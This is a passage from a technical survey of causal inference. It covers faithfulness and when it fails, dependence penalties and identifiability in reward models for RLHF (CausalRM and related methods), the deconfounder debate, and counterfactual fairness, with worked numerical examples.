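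Robins and colleagues prove that when Z may be hidden, faithfulness gives pointwise consistency but not uniform consistency. The pointwise consistent test returns "no effect" if X and Y appear independent, and otherwise returns no conclusion, because Z could have caused the correlation. For every sample size, some faithful weights produce a large effect but a correlation too small to detect. They also prove that in linear models with normal noise, measuring more variables doesn't help as long as hidden common causes remain possible.

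A Bayesian could object that this is too pessimistic, because the set of misleading weights shrinks as the sample grows, and an analyst with a fixed, smooth prior over the weights will assign that set less and less probability. Robins and colleagues accept this, but the objection depends on the analyst's prior probability that X and Y have no hidden common cause. If that probability is very small relative to the sample size, the Bayesian test remains inconclusive. For preference data it probably should be small, since thoroughness, expertise and choice of topic are all plausible common causes.

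### Strong faithfulness

One remedy is to assume that near-cancellations don't occur either. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012) defines a distribution as λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for every two variables and every set S of other variables, the correlation between the two with S held fixed is zero when S d-separates them and larger than λ in absolute value when it doesn't. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness. For any positive λ, procedures such as the PC algorithm become uniformly consistent if there are no hidden common causes.

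However, the excluded cases now have volume in the space of possible weights, because each surface of exact cancellation becomes a slab. Larger graphs have more slabs. Uhler and colleagues calculated how much of the space the slabs fill, assuming that each weight is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1.

The simplest case is a tree, in which only one path connects any two variables, so nothing can cancel. Strong faithfulness can still fail in a tree if an arrow is too weak. A given weight has probability λ of lying within λ of zero, and a tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows. The probability that at least one arrow is too weak is therefore

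1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1)

which is a lower bound on the share of distributions that fail. For λ = 0.01 it is about 9% with ten variables and 63% with a hundred.

Uhler and colleagues also simulated 10,000 random graphs with ten variables for each setting. The table gives the results for sparse graphs, in which a variable has two neighbours on average.

| λ | Lower bound for a ten-variable tree | Share of sparse ten-variable graphs that fail |
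|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 9% | about 90% |
| 0.001 | 1% | about 70% |

The shares are so high because strong faithfulness requires many correlations to be large enough at once. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair has 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, which makes 11,520 correlations. Strong faithfulness fails if even one of the correlations that the graph does not set to zero is too small.

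λ is roughly the smallest correlation that a dataset of n examples can distinguish from zero. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 0.01 corresponds to roughly 10,000 examples and 0.001 to roughly a million. By this estimate, about 70% of the sparse graphs contained at least one dependence that a million examples could easily miss.

These percentages assume that weights are uniformly distributed. All the surfaces of exact cancellation pass through the point where every weight is zero, so a distribution with more small weights would produce more failures, and one with more large weights fewer. Uhler and colleagues also repeated the simulations with every weight at least 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 in size, which is the relevant case for a developer who is content to miss weak effects. This removed a large part of the failures in trees. It helped less in graphs with a loop (ignoring the direction of the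 arrows), and made almost no difference in graphs with many parallel routes between two variables, because large effects can cancel as well as small ones. The *RRM* graph has such loops, since each response can affect the label through S and, if H₁ is true, through A.

Uhler and colleagues study searches in which the order of the variables is unknown, so their result does not mean that *RRM* has a 70% chance of failing. They note that the faithfulness problem disappears if the order is known and every variable is measured. In the headings example, an analyst who knew that length comes before headings and headings before the score would regress the score on both and find the −0.3. With preference data, the order is known, because the prompt comes before the responses and the responses before the label, but *RRM* has no measurements of S and A.

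Zhang and Spirtes also offer a weaker assumption, the k-Constraint, which allows weak arrows. It requires the correlation between two variables, whatever else one holds fixed, to be at least k times the direct effect of one on the other. A small correlation therefore implies a small effect, which Zhang and Spirtes suggest is what social scientists implicitly assume when they discard insignificant variables. The constraint could also serve as a sensitivity analysis. If a score's correlation with length is 0.01 and k is 0.1, the direct effect of length is at most 0.1. A developer who reported this bound would have to state a value for k, and readers could then judge whether effects might cancel more than that value allows. Under the k-Constraint, tests have to return "no conclusion" more often, as they do in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness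 Assumption* (2015), which weakens the requirement further.

### When one variable is a function of another

The measure-zero argument assumes that each variable has some randomness of its own. If one variable is an exact function of others, faithfulness can fail for every choice of weights. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which X is a list of numbers, Y is their average, and Z is Y plus noise. Y causes Z, but Y and Z are independent given X because the list determines the average. X and Z are also independent given Y, because the list affects Z only through its average. No causal graph over these three variables implies exactly those independences, because any graph that implies both also implies that Z is independent of X and Y, which is false here.

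*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains that the PC algorithm would delete the line between Y and Z because of the first independence and the line between X and Z because of the second, leaving Z with no causes.

If the artifact A in *RRM* is a statistic in the ordinary sense, anyone who has both responses can calculate it, just as anyone can calculate the average from its inputs. This comparison follows from the definitions in *RRM*, not from a published critique.

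If raters always choose the longer response, length determines every label in the dataset. But when a hundred of these raters compare the same two responses, the difference in length is the same each time, so it cannot vary with the label. R1, the independence of A and C given the responses, therefore holds whether raters judge only by length or ignore it. Since R1 holds with or without the arrow from A to C, we cannot use it to tell whether the arrow exists.

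Faithfulness requires two variables joined by an arrow to stay dependent whatever else one holds fixed. If the arrow from A to C exists, R1 contradicts this requirement. Removing the arrow doesn't resolve the conflict, because the same argument applies to S, the contextual signal. S is a function of the prompt and the two responses, so it is independent of C once all three are fixed, but both versions of the graph have an arrow from S to C. An analyst who took faithfulness literally would have to conclude that the quality of a response doesn't affect the label either. The six variables in *RRM* therefore cannot be faithful to either version of the graph if S and A are both statistics. The "traditional" graph of a reward model in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* also has an artifact that depends only on the response, so an argument from faithfulness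 would have the same problem.

Liu and colleagues add random noise to S and A in the proof of Proposition 3.1, which could remove the conflict, depending on what the noise represents. Suppose A is a rater's impression of which response is longer, and impressions differ between raters who see the same pair. Raters to whom the first response looks longer choose it more often, so A and C are dependent given the responses, and R1 could reveal the arrow. But no one can compute an impression from the text, so A is no longer a statistic. The equation P(C | X, Y₁, Y₂) = P(C | S, A) also fails, because a rater's impressions predict that rater's choice better than the texts alone do.

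The noise doesn't help if it is instead an error in the developer's measurement of length and raters respond to the actual length. Measured length then varies only by chance between comparisons of the same pair, so this variation is unrelated to the label whether or not raters care about length.

R2, the independence of A and C given S, does not have this defect, because A is not a function of S. In the *RRM* graph, holding S fixed blocks every route between A and C except the direct arrow, so no other effect can cancel the arrow's. If a developer could measure both S and A, and A varied at each value of S, testing R2 would show, without assuming faithfulness, whether the arrow exists.

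### Systems that hold a variable steady

The measure-zero argument also assumes that nothing has tuned the weights so that influences cancel. That assumption fails for a house with a thermostat, which runs the furnace just enough to offset the cooling from cold weather. The indoor temperature therefore hardly changes and correlates with neither the weather nor the furnace's output.

In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a control system of this kind. The controlled quantity is the sum of an outside disturbance and the controller's output. The controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the gap between that quantity and its target. The table shows the correlations over 1,000 simulated seconds. Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero.

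| Variables | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and controlled quantity | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and controlled quantity | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled quantity | −0.999 |

The correlations are close to zero where there is a direct causal link and close to −1 where there is none, which is almost the reverse of the causal structure. Longer runs or small changes to the system's parameters would not alter this pattern, because the controller adjusts to whatever disturbance arrives. Kennaway adds that the data from each simulated system are faithful to some causal graph, but never to the real one. An analyst who checked whether any graph fitted the data faithfully would find one and have no reason to suspect it was wrong.

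A control loop contains a cycle, so it falls outside the theory of acyclic graphs. But the broader objection, that balanced influences are common in some fields, doesn't depend on cycles. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful systems to rational numbers. A real number drawn at random has probability zero of being rational, yet people use rational numbers all the time because they don't choose numbers at random.

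Andersen's main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where the water's saltiness changes greatly with the tides. Two kinds of ion pump in the slugs' muscle cells together keep their internal salt balance steady. Salt in the water affects the cells by several routes, but over the range that the slugs normally encounter, external and internal saltiness are independent. Even if the strengths of these mechanisms were once random, slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so the survivors have balanced ones. Andersen also argues that whether the balance is exact matters little, since researchers who don't yet know the causal structure can't distinguish a true violation of faithfulness from an apparent one. According to *When Dependence Disappears*, nonlinear dynamical systems are another structural source of near-independence.

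People can produce such a balance on purpose. Weinberger reports an argument by Nancy Cartwright and Kevin Hoover that failures of faithfulness are probable where a policymaker is trying to make two causal paths cancel. A developer who monitors a measure of length bias and adjusts the training process until the measure reads zero is in much the same position. (Interpretability researchers have found an unplanned relative of this in neural networks, called self-repair, where later layers compensate for a component that a researcher has switched off.)

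### Independence produced by training

Penalties on dependence, such as ODIN's correlation term and the MMD penalties, automate what that developer does by hand. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* describes another such method, Causal-Debias, which minimises the dependence between a model's internal representations and spurious attributes. The rest of this argument extends Cartwright and Hoover's point to such penalties, and it rests on algebra rather than a reported experiment.

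Suppose that raters score responses in proportion to thoroughness, with a weight of 0.6, and do not care about length. Thoroughness and length both have variance one and a correlation of 0.5, because thorough responses tend to be longer. A reward model can detect both features, and its score is

score = b × length + c × thoroughness

An ordinary model trained to minimise squared error correctly learns b = 0 and c = 0.6. Its score ignores length but has a covariance of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with it. If we require the covariance to be zero, then b + 0.5c = 0, and the model with the lowest squared error under this condition has c = 0.6 and b = −0.3. The penalty therefore makes the model deduct 0.3 for each unit of length, which it previously ignored.

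Training with such a penalty pushes b toward the value that produces the cancellation. If b were uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the covariance would be within 0.01 of zero only 1% of the time, but with a strong penalty it is that close almost every time.

Finding that a score is independent of length supports the claim that length has no influence only to the extent that the finding would be surprising if length did have an influence. It might be quite surprising in a model that nobody trained to be independent of length. But in a model trained with a penalty that encourages independence, the finding is expected whether or not length has an influence, so it provides little evidence for the claim. Fawkes and Evans's proof that invariant models have measure zero among those satisfying a set of independences also supports this conclusion.

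A change in the correlation between thoroughness and length would expose the problem, but fresh data from the same source would not, because the correlation there would be the same. If the language model started padding its responses at random, the correlation would fall towards zero and the score would start to drop with length. If RLHF strengthened the correlation to 0.9, the covariance would become −0.3 + 0.54 = 0.24, and longer responses would again score higher on average.

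The penalties can still reduce an artifact's influence. In Veitch and colleagues' suffix experiment, swapping the suffixes confirmed that the matching penalty had made predictions less sensitive to them. That result is much better evidence than a low value of the quantity that training minimised. Independence from a feature that no penalty targeted is also better evidence, unless that feature is closely related to one that a penalty did target.

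### Inferences that need no faithfulness

An analyst who already has the right graph can calculate the effect of an intervention from the Markov condition and overlap, as in the job-training example. Cancellation does not interfere with that calculation. In the smoking example, X and Y are uncorrelated, but an analyst who had measured Z could regress Y on both X and Z and find the effect of 0.72.

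Robins and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the order of the variables is known and the common causes are measured, uniformly consistent tests for an effect exist without any faithfulness assumption. Such tests also exist for randomised experiments, where nothing that came before the treatment can influence it. In observational data, however, if the common causes are continuous or have very many possible values, uniform consistency requires further assumptions about how smoothly the outcome or the treatment varies with them. Prompts and responses can take a practically unlimited number of values, so a developer who wants to adjust for them needs either such an assumption or a reliable summary of the text.

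Observed dependence can also refute a graph without assuming faithfulness. Under H₀ in *RRM*, the label is independent of length among pairs with the same value of S. If a developer with a trustworthy measure of S found that longer responses won more often among such pairs, H₀ would be false for those raters, whatever the weights were. The signatures of counterfactual invariance work the same way. The developer still has to rule out selection, which can create a dependence not predicted by a graph that omits it.

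Chance is easier to deal with, because tests for association, unlike tests for hidden causation, can be uniformly consistent. A correlation of 0.01 is about twice its standard error in a sample of 40,000, whatever process produced it, so a developer can decide in advance how much data a refutation would take. But such refutations often rule out little. If longer responses win 60% of a large number of comparisons, that rules out every graph with no open path between length and winning, but all three explanations from the earlier length example remain possible.

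## Whether assumed sufficient statistics can be recovered from data

To test whether length matters at a given level of quality, a developer needs a measure of quality. *RRM* assumes that such a measure, S, exists, and other papers assume similar summaries that they call "causal factors" or "intent". They often conflate the claim that some summary of the text carries everything relevant to the label with the claim that training finds it.

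### A sufficient summary always exists

The full text of two responses is trivially a sufficient summary for predicting which one a rater will pick, but a single number is always sufficient too. Let p be the share of raters who would prefer the first response in a given pair. Once p is known, the wording of the responses doesn't help predict what a randomly chosen rater will pick. This holds whatever the raters care about, because p already reflects their preferences, including any preference for longer responses.

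The substantive claim is that the text divides into a part that should affect the score and a part that shouldn't, and that this division can be identified from the data. Sufficiency doesn't establish this. *RRM* assumes that S and A together predict the label as well as the full text does. That assumption would hold if S were p and A were the difference in word count, and it would also hold if the two were swapped.

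### Rotated factors produce the same text

Without labels or further assumptions, no amount of data is enough to recover the division. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). In a disentangled representation, each coordinate tracks a single underlying factor.

Suppose that every response has a thoroughness u and a verbosity v, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. Now define

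- a = (u + v) / √2
- b = (u − v) / √2

These are the same points plotted on axes turned by 45 degrees. Both a and b are normal with variance one, and their covariance is (var(u) − var(v)) / 2 = 0, so they are independent as well. Because u and v can be calculated from a and b, any process that writes responses from u and v can also be described as writing them from a and b, and the texts fit both descriptions equally well. But a model that learns a and b has mixed up the two factors, so padding a response changes both a and b.

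This is easy to see with normal distributions, because a round cloud of points looks the same after a rotation. The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a density, including uniform ones, though their re-encodings are more complicated than a rotation. Such factors always have infinitely many re-encodings that leave the data the same but make every new coordinate depend on every old one.

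Locatello and colleagues do not rule the task out, since real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. They also used six methods to train more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. The random seed and tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

Reward models are trained on labels, which remove some of the ambiguity. The labels vary along the direction that raters respond to, so a model that predicts them well has to learn that direction, even if it isn't the one the developer wants. The direction is u if raters reward only thoroughness, and a if they value thoroughness and verbosity equally.

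### What additional data can settle

Data from a second environment can rule out the rotated axes. Suppose another website has equally thorough writers whose verbosity varies more, with a variance of 4. The covariance of a and b there is (1 − 4) / 2 = −1.5, so they are no longer independent, but u and v still are. An analyst who assumes that the true factors are independent in both environments can therefore reject a and b. Matched pairs of responses that differ only in verbosity also help, because the line between the two responses in the learned space runs in the verbosity direction. A developer can make such pairs by editing responses, provided the edits change only verbosity.

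Identifiability theorems generalise these ideas, and each needs its own assumptions. According to *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026), two environments besides the original are enough to recover both a causal graph and its mechanisms, even if the mechanisms are nonlinear. Many earlier results needed more environments for larger graphs. The proof assumes faithfulness, invertible mechanisms, and a shift in every variable's own noise between environments. It also assumes there are no hidden common causes or selection, so it would not cover the raters whose expertise affects both their prompts and their preferences.

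Two theorems address reward models directly. The first, in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025), assumes that the developer has recorded a surrogate for the bias, such as response length. A latent variable is "bias-free" if it is independent of the surrogate. The bias-free variables are identifiable up to an invertible transformation if the surrogate has at least two values and every event that involves the biased variables differs in probability between at least two of them.

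This definition has the same drawback as the ODIN and MMD penalties. In the earlier length example, thoroughness correlates with length, so a reward model trained on the bias-free variables would ignore thoroughness too.

The other theorem uses several labellers instead of a surrogate. Each labeller cares about a different subset of the latent variables, and the theorem recovers the variables they all care about. For example, if experts like accuracy and jargon, while other users like accuracy and a friendly tone, the shared variable is accuracy. The theorem assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of the latent variables and that the weights vary enough between people. To equate the shared variables with the bias-free ones, Ng and colleagues must also assume that every labeller cares about all the wanted factors and that no unwanted factor influences everyone. Length could easily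 influence everyone, and they acknowledge that a spurious factor on which all labellers rely would be indistinguishable from a causal one.

### CausalRM and its two latents

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yupei Yang and colleagues, accepted at ICML 2026) tries to separate causal from non-causal information without specifying any bias in advance. An ordinary reward model calculates its score directly from the embedding h, a list of numbers with which a language model represents a prompt and response. The paper's method, CausalRM, first converts h into a "causal" latent z_c, with 128 numbers, and a "non-causal" latent z_nc, with 512, and then calculates the score from z_c alone.

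The training objective has four parts:

- The usual preference loss makes the scores predict the raters' choices.
- A compression penalty on each latent discourages it from keeping information about h.
- A reconstruction loss requires the two latents together to reproduce h, so that the model doesn't simply discard information.
- An adversarial head tries to predict the raters' choices from z_nc, while training adjusts z_nc to make this prediction fail.

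The adversary acts only on z_nc, so it does not remove length from the latent that determines the score. Suppose that raters like length for its own sake, so that length helps to predict their choices. The preference loss then favours keeping length in z_c. The adversary penalises leaving it in z_nc, and the reconstruction loss penalises dropping it altogether. All of these push length into the supposedly causal latent. Only the compression penalty on z_c pushes the other way, and it does so for quality as well. This argument follows from the form of the objective, not from a reported experiment. (The adversary is also a linear predictor, so z_nc could keep information about preferences that only a more flexible predictor would detect.)

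### The conditions of Theorem H.2

In the multi-environment theorem mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues argue that z_c is identifiable up to re-encoding. Here z̃_c denotes the learned version. The table lists the theorem's conditions and where each would have to come from.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Invertible mixing | The representation of the text determines both true latents exactly | The text and the language model |
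| Stable reward | Given z_c, the reward depends on neither z_nc nor the environment | The raters |
| Spurious shifts only | Environments differ only in how the spurious features arise | The choice of environments |
| A1, sufficient variability | Any event that depends on z_nc has different probabilities in at least two environments | The data |
| A2, invariance | z̃_c has the same distribution in every environment | Training, but the objective has no such term |
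| A3, minimal sufficiency | z_c is the smallest summary that predicts the reward, and z̃_c also predicts it fully | The definition of z_c, and the preference loss |

The proof first shows that z̃_c cannot depend on z_nc. If it did, some event concerning z̃_c would involve z_nc. By A1, that event would have different probabilities in two environments, but A2 rules this out. So z̃_c is a function of z_c alone. If that function gave two different values of z_c the same code, z̃_c would be a smaller summary that still predicted the reward. That would contradict the minimality in A3, so the function must be invertible.

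The argument is valid, but the training procedure does not implement it, because the objective never compares environments. If we treat the training data as a single environment, A2 holds trivially and A1 fails, because there is no second environment in which a probability could differ. If we divide the data into several environments, A1 may hold, but nothing in the objective enforces A2. The helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, the dataset used in the dialogue experiments, can't serve as environments. Raters judged them by different standards, which violates the stable-reward condition.

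A3 is the condition closest to what CausalRM optimises, since the preference loss favours prediction and the penalty on z_c favours compression. But the smallest summary of a text that keeps all its information about the reward is the distribution of the reward given the text. If the reward is its expected value given the text plus noise of a fixed kind, the theorem's "causal factors" reduce to one number, the expected reward, up to re-encoding. That number does not represent factuality, tone and length separately, and it already includes whatever weight raters gave to length.

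A bias in the human labels therefore counts as causal. If raters prefer longer responses at equal quality, the reward depends on length, so z_c must include length to satisfy the stable-reward condition. The theorem then guarantees that the learned representation preserves the bias. The theorem could help with the hidden-thoroughness explanation of length bias, in which length merely accompanies the thoroughness that raters value. If thoroughness can be determined from the text and only thoroughness affects the label, the smallest sufficient summary leaves length out.

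### What CausalRM achieved

Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two other methods, GoalRM and InfoRM. InfoRM also compresses the embedding, but into a single latent. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary model | Better of GoalRM and InfoRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference accuracy, mathematics, familiar benchmarks | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
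| Preference accuracy, mathematics, new benchmarks | 83.0 | 82.5 | 85.6 |
| Preference accuracy, dialogue, new benchmarks | 59.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Correct answers after RLHF, familiar benchmarks | 67.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Correct answers after RLHF, new benchmarks | 83.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Reward falls when a correct final answer is made wrong | 65.0 | 70.1 | 86.1 |

Yang and colleagues argue that CausalRM responds more strongly to what should matter and less strongly to what shouldn't. Their most direct evidence for the stronger response is the last row, where they changed only the final answer of a correct solution and CausalRM lowered its score more often than any other model did. As evidence for the weaker response, they point to the flat averages across length bins. ODIN and an MMD penalty gave less even averages, although length was specified as the bias for both methods. They acknowledge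 that recovering true causal mechanisms from purely observational preference data remains an open problem in general, and they present the theorem as theoretical grounding under suitable conditions.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The team added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones. When only one response in a pair has the phrase, the probability that it is the chosen one is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. A representation sufficient for predicting these labels therefore has to keep information about the phrase. Yet when the phrase appeared at random in the test data, CausalRM's accuracy on familiar dialogue benchmarks was only 1.7 points lower than after training on clean data, while the ordinary model's was 11.4 points lower. CausalRM must have largely ignored the phrase, as a developer would want.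 But a representation that ignores the phrase does not satisfy A3 for these labels, so the robustness needs another explanation.

The compression penalties are a likely reason for CausalRM's success. On the same test, removing the adversary lowered the score by 3.3 points, while removing both compression penalties lowered it by 24.6. Yang and colleagues read their ablations as evidence that the components complement one another, which is compatible with this explanation. CausalRM may well be a good regulariser whose success doesn't depend on having found the causal factors.

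### Using the prompt to define what is wanted

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, by Yunsheng Lu and colleagues (April 2026), avoids relying on the raters to define the division. In its graph, W is the intent behind a prompt and Z is an artifact that is independent of both the prompt and the intent. The two contribute separately to the numerical representation of a response:

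response = f(W) + g(Z)

If several models answer the same prompt, f(W) is the same in every answer and g(Z) varies. This is the matched-pairs idea with four responses per prompt. Lu and colleagues trained a decoder to predict a prompt's embedding from a response to it, expecting the artifacts to average out. The decoder's error on a new response measures how far it strays from the prompt. They used this error during reward model training to favour responses that keep to the prompt.

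Their theorems bound how much an artifact can affect the decoder's prediction. The representation keeps only the 192 strongest features of each response, and the bound is useful only if artifacts rarely change which features those are. The effects of artifacts must therefore be small compared with the gap between the features that the intent activates and the rest. Part of the bound depends on the size of the artifacts and does not shrink as the training set grows.

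Independence from the prompt is a stronger assumption than anything CausalRM requires of its two latents, which may correlate. Length and sycophancy violate it because they depend on the prompt. If all four models write long answers to complicated questions, length doesn't average out across their answers, and the decoder can use it as a clue to the intent. Such biases satisfy the assumption only if Z is defined as a departure from what is usual for the prompt.

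On the other hand, biased raters cannot corrupt the decoder, because it uses no preference labels. It ranked an original response above a longer or more sycophantic rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but ranked the rater's choice above the rejected response in only 48.7%, which is about chance. Lu and colleagues present this as a sign that the decoder's signal complements human judgement. The result also means relevance to the prompt was a small part of what raters judged in those pairs.

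The final reward model does use the labels. Lu and colleagues derive its ideal reward as the ordinary reward minus a multiple of the decoder's error. If the ordinary reward includes a preference for length, subtracting something unrelated to length leaves that preference in place. In practice, the change was larger than this formula suggests. When choosing between longer and shorter versions of the same responses, the ordinary nine-billion-parameter model split roughly 25 to 75, and the new model split 48 to 52. Either the decoder's error differed between the versions or training had effects that the formula omits.

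Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%, compared with 85.9% for the team's adaptation of *RRM*, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. The decoder treats a refusal to answer a harmful question as off-topic, so Lu and colleagues switched off the decoder's signal in the most extreme cases, about 7% of the training data. They also warn that the decoder can favour a response that is on-topic but wrong.

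### The deconfounder dispute

In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018), Yixin Wang and David Blei proposed the deconfounder, which learns a latent variable meant to stand in for hidden common causes. Statisticians have argued about the method at length. In the paper's main case study, the causes are the actors in a film and the outcome is its revenue. Budget is a plausible hidden common cause, since expensive films hire certain actors and also tend to earn more.

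The deconfounder fits a factor model, in which a few hidden variables explain which actors tend to appear together. It estimates those variables for each film and holds them fixed when it estimates each actor's effect. The justification uses d-separation. A hidden variable that influences several causes makes them correlate, so if the causes are independent given a substitute Z, no such variable can remain. A variable that influences only one cause could remain, so Wang and Blei assume that every such confounder has been measured.

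In *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, D'Amour (2019) showed that inferring the hidden variable from the causes does not, in general, identify their effects. In a linear example with normal noise, the causes leave the scale of the hidden variable undetermined. Effects with the opposite sign and effects nearly twice as large as the true ones both fit the same data, and adding more causes did not narrow the range. D'Amour also proved that if the outcome can depend on the causes and the hidden variable in any way, the effects are never identifiable, except in the trivial case where confounding makes no difference.

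Reconstructing the hidden variable perfectly doesn't help, because it eliminates overlap. If a film's budget can be inferred exactly from its cast, all films with the same cast have the same budget, and we cannot use the data to separate the effect of the cast from the effect of the budget.

Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020), in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object that causes can be independent of one another without being independent of the potential outcome. In a film version of one of their counterexamples, a studio casts exactly one of two stars in its promising films, and both or neither in the others, with all four combinations equally common. Each star's presence is then unrelated to the other's and to how promising the film is. A factor model therefore has no correlation to explain and adjusts for nothing, even though films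 with exactly one star earn more because they were promising to begin with.

Wang and Blei defended the deconfounder more than once. In *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2019), a reply with the same main title as the original paper, they deny that the theory has foundational errors but advise against using the method when the causes influence one another. *Multiple Causes* (2019) adds a proof that the deconfounder estimates the effects correctly when they are identifiable. *Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) restates the assumptions that some variable must both make the causes independent and remove the confounding, and that the causes must determine that variable exactly. The counterexamples violate these assumptions. When the assumptions hold, the hidden confounders are "effectively observed" through their many effects. Wang and Blei add that researchers who use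 the method must still try to measure confounders.

Ogburn and colleagues then agreed that the restated assumptions suffice to control for confounding, but called the claim unsurprising. They also returned to the lack of overlap. If the cast determines Z, no films have the same cast and a different value of Z, so the average revenue of such films is undefined, yet the original theorems use such averages. Wang and Blei acknowledge the lack of overlap and use further technical assumptions to handle it.

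*Naïve regression requires weaker assumptions than factor models* (Grimmer, Knox and Stewart, 2020) further weakened the practical case for the deconfounder. The substitute confounder is a function of the causes, so it gives no new information to an analyst who already has them. Grimmer and colleagues prove that, under the deconfounder's assumptions, an ordinary regression on the causes also approaches the right answer as the number of causes grows. In the film data, both methods attributed $15.5 billion of revenue to cameos by the comic-book writer Stan Lee, who is on screen for about 200 seconds. Adjusting for the recorded budget gave far more reasonable results.

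Unlike the deconfounder, which adds a substitute confounder, CausalRM discards part of the text's information. This can change the answer, but whether the answer improves depends on what the model discards. Similarly, Grimmer and colleagues found that a variant of the deconfounder that uses only some of the causes needs further untestable assumptions.

The overlap problem applies more directly to raters whose expertise nobody has recorded. A model might try to infer their expertise from the prompts they write. The better this works, the fewer non-experts will have written the kinds of prompts that experts write, and the less the data will show about which responses non-experts would prefer for those prompts. D'Amour recommends measuring proxies instead, which are variables that the hidden cause influences but that have no causal link of their own with the causes or the outcome. In a simulation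 with 15,000 records, the estimated effect depended on an arbitrary technical setting until D'Amour added two proxies. For preference data, a short subject quiz might serve as a proxy, since its score would reflect expertise without affecting which response the rater picks.

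## How fairness guarantees change under hidden common causes and selection

Fairness datasets usually record the protected attribute, such as race or sex, that a decision should not depend on, but they leave out much of what connects that attribute with school grades, criminal records and wages. Causal definitions of fairness depend on those connections, so a predictor that is fair according to the assumed graph may be unfair in use.

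### Counterfactual fairness in an admissions example

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other features, and Ŷ(a′) the prediction the person would have received if A had been a′. Then Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

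P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every group a′. Both sides describe the same people, those who actually have features x and belong to group a. This is counterfactual invariance applied to a protected attribute, except that it compares probabilities when the prediction involves chance.

Suppose a university ranks applicants by a test score T, and that

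T = 60 + U − 6A

where A is 0 or 1 and U is the applicant's preparation, which nobody records and which has the same distribution in both groups. Belonging to group 1 costs every applicant six points, perhaps because that group's schools don't teach the test format. An applicant from group 1 scores 62. Three steps give the score this applicant would have had in group 0:

1. *Abduction* infers the hidden factors from the recorded ones. Since 62 = 60 + U − 6, U is 8.
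2. *Action* sets A to 0 and leaves U alone.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything downstream of A, so the score becomes 60 + 8 = 68.

Ranking by raw score is therefore unfair to this applicant, who counts as a 62 but would have counted as a 68 in the other group. Ranking by T + 6A is fair, because it gives 68 either way. A fair ranking here has to use group membership. Kusner and colleagues prove the same for linear models in which the group influences a feature but not the outcome being predicted.

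They also show that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that are not downstream of the protected attribute. This version of the guarantee requires knowing only which variables those are, not the rest of the graph. But almost everything a university records about an applicant may be downstream of race and sex, so in practice the predictor needs estimates of hidden factors such as U, and those estimates depend on equations like the one above.

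Kusner and colleagues tried this on survey data from 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex influence all three. A predictor that used race, sex, college grades and test scores had a root-mean-square error of 0.873, and one that ignored race and sex had an error of 0.894. Their two counterfactually fair predictors had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, which are 5–6% higher than the first predictor's. They found the other two predictors unfair with respect to race by simulating counterfactual students from their own fitted model, so this finding depends on the model's accuracy.

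### When some influences are acceptable

Counterfactual fairness forbids any influence of the protected attribute on the prediction, while path-specific fairness forbids only influence along paths someone has judged unfair. The standard example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, where women's applications succeeded less often than men's because women tended to apply for more competitive courses. The graph has a path from sex through choice of course to admission, and perhaps also a direct arrow from sex to admission.

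If we regard the choice of course as the applicant's own, a predictor may use it. The prediction then only has to stay the same when we change sex along the direct arrow and hold the choice of course at its actual value. Someone who thinks upbringing steers women away from certain subjects could call the path through course choice unfair, and no admissions data would settle the disagreement. Path-specific fairness also relies more heavily on the graph, because the analyst has to separate the effects of each path and not just find their total.

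### What the graph must get right

In the test example, the counterfactual score of 68 is correct only if group membership causes the whole six-point gap. Suppose group membership lowers scores by only four points, and the other two come from a hidden common cause, such as the region where a family has lived for generations. The applicant would then have scored 66 in group 0. The ranking by T + 6A gives the actual applicant 68 and the counterfactual one 66, so it favours group 1 by two points. The data look the same in both cases because both produce a six-point gap.

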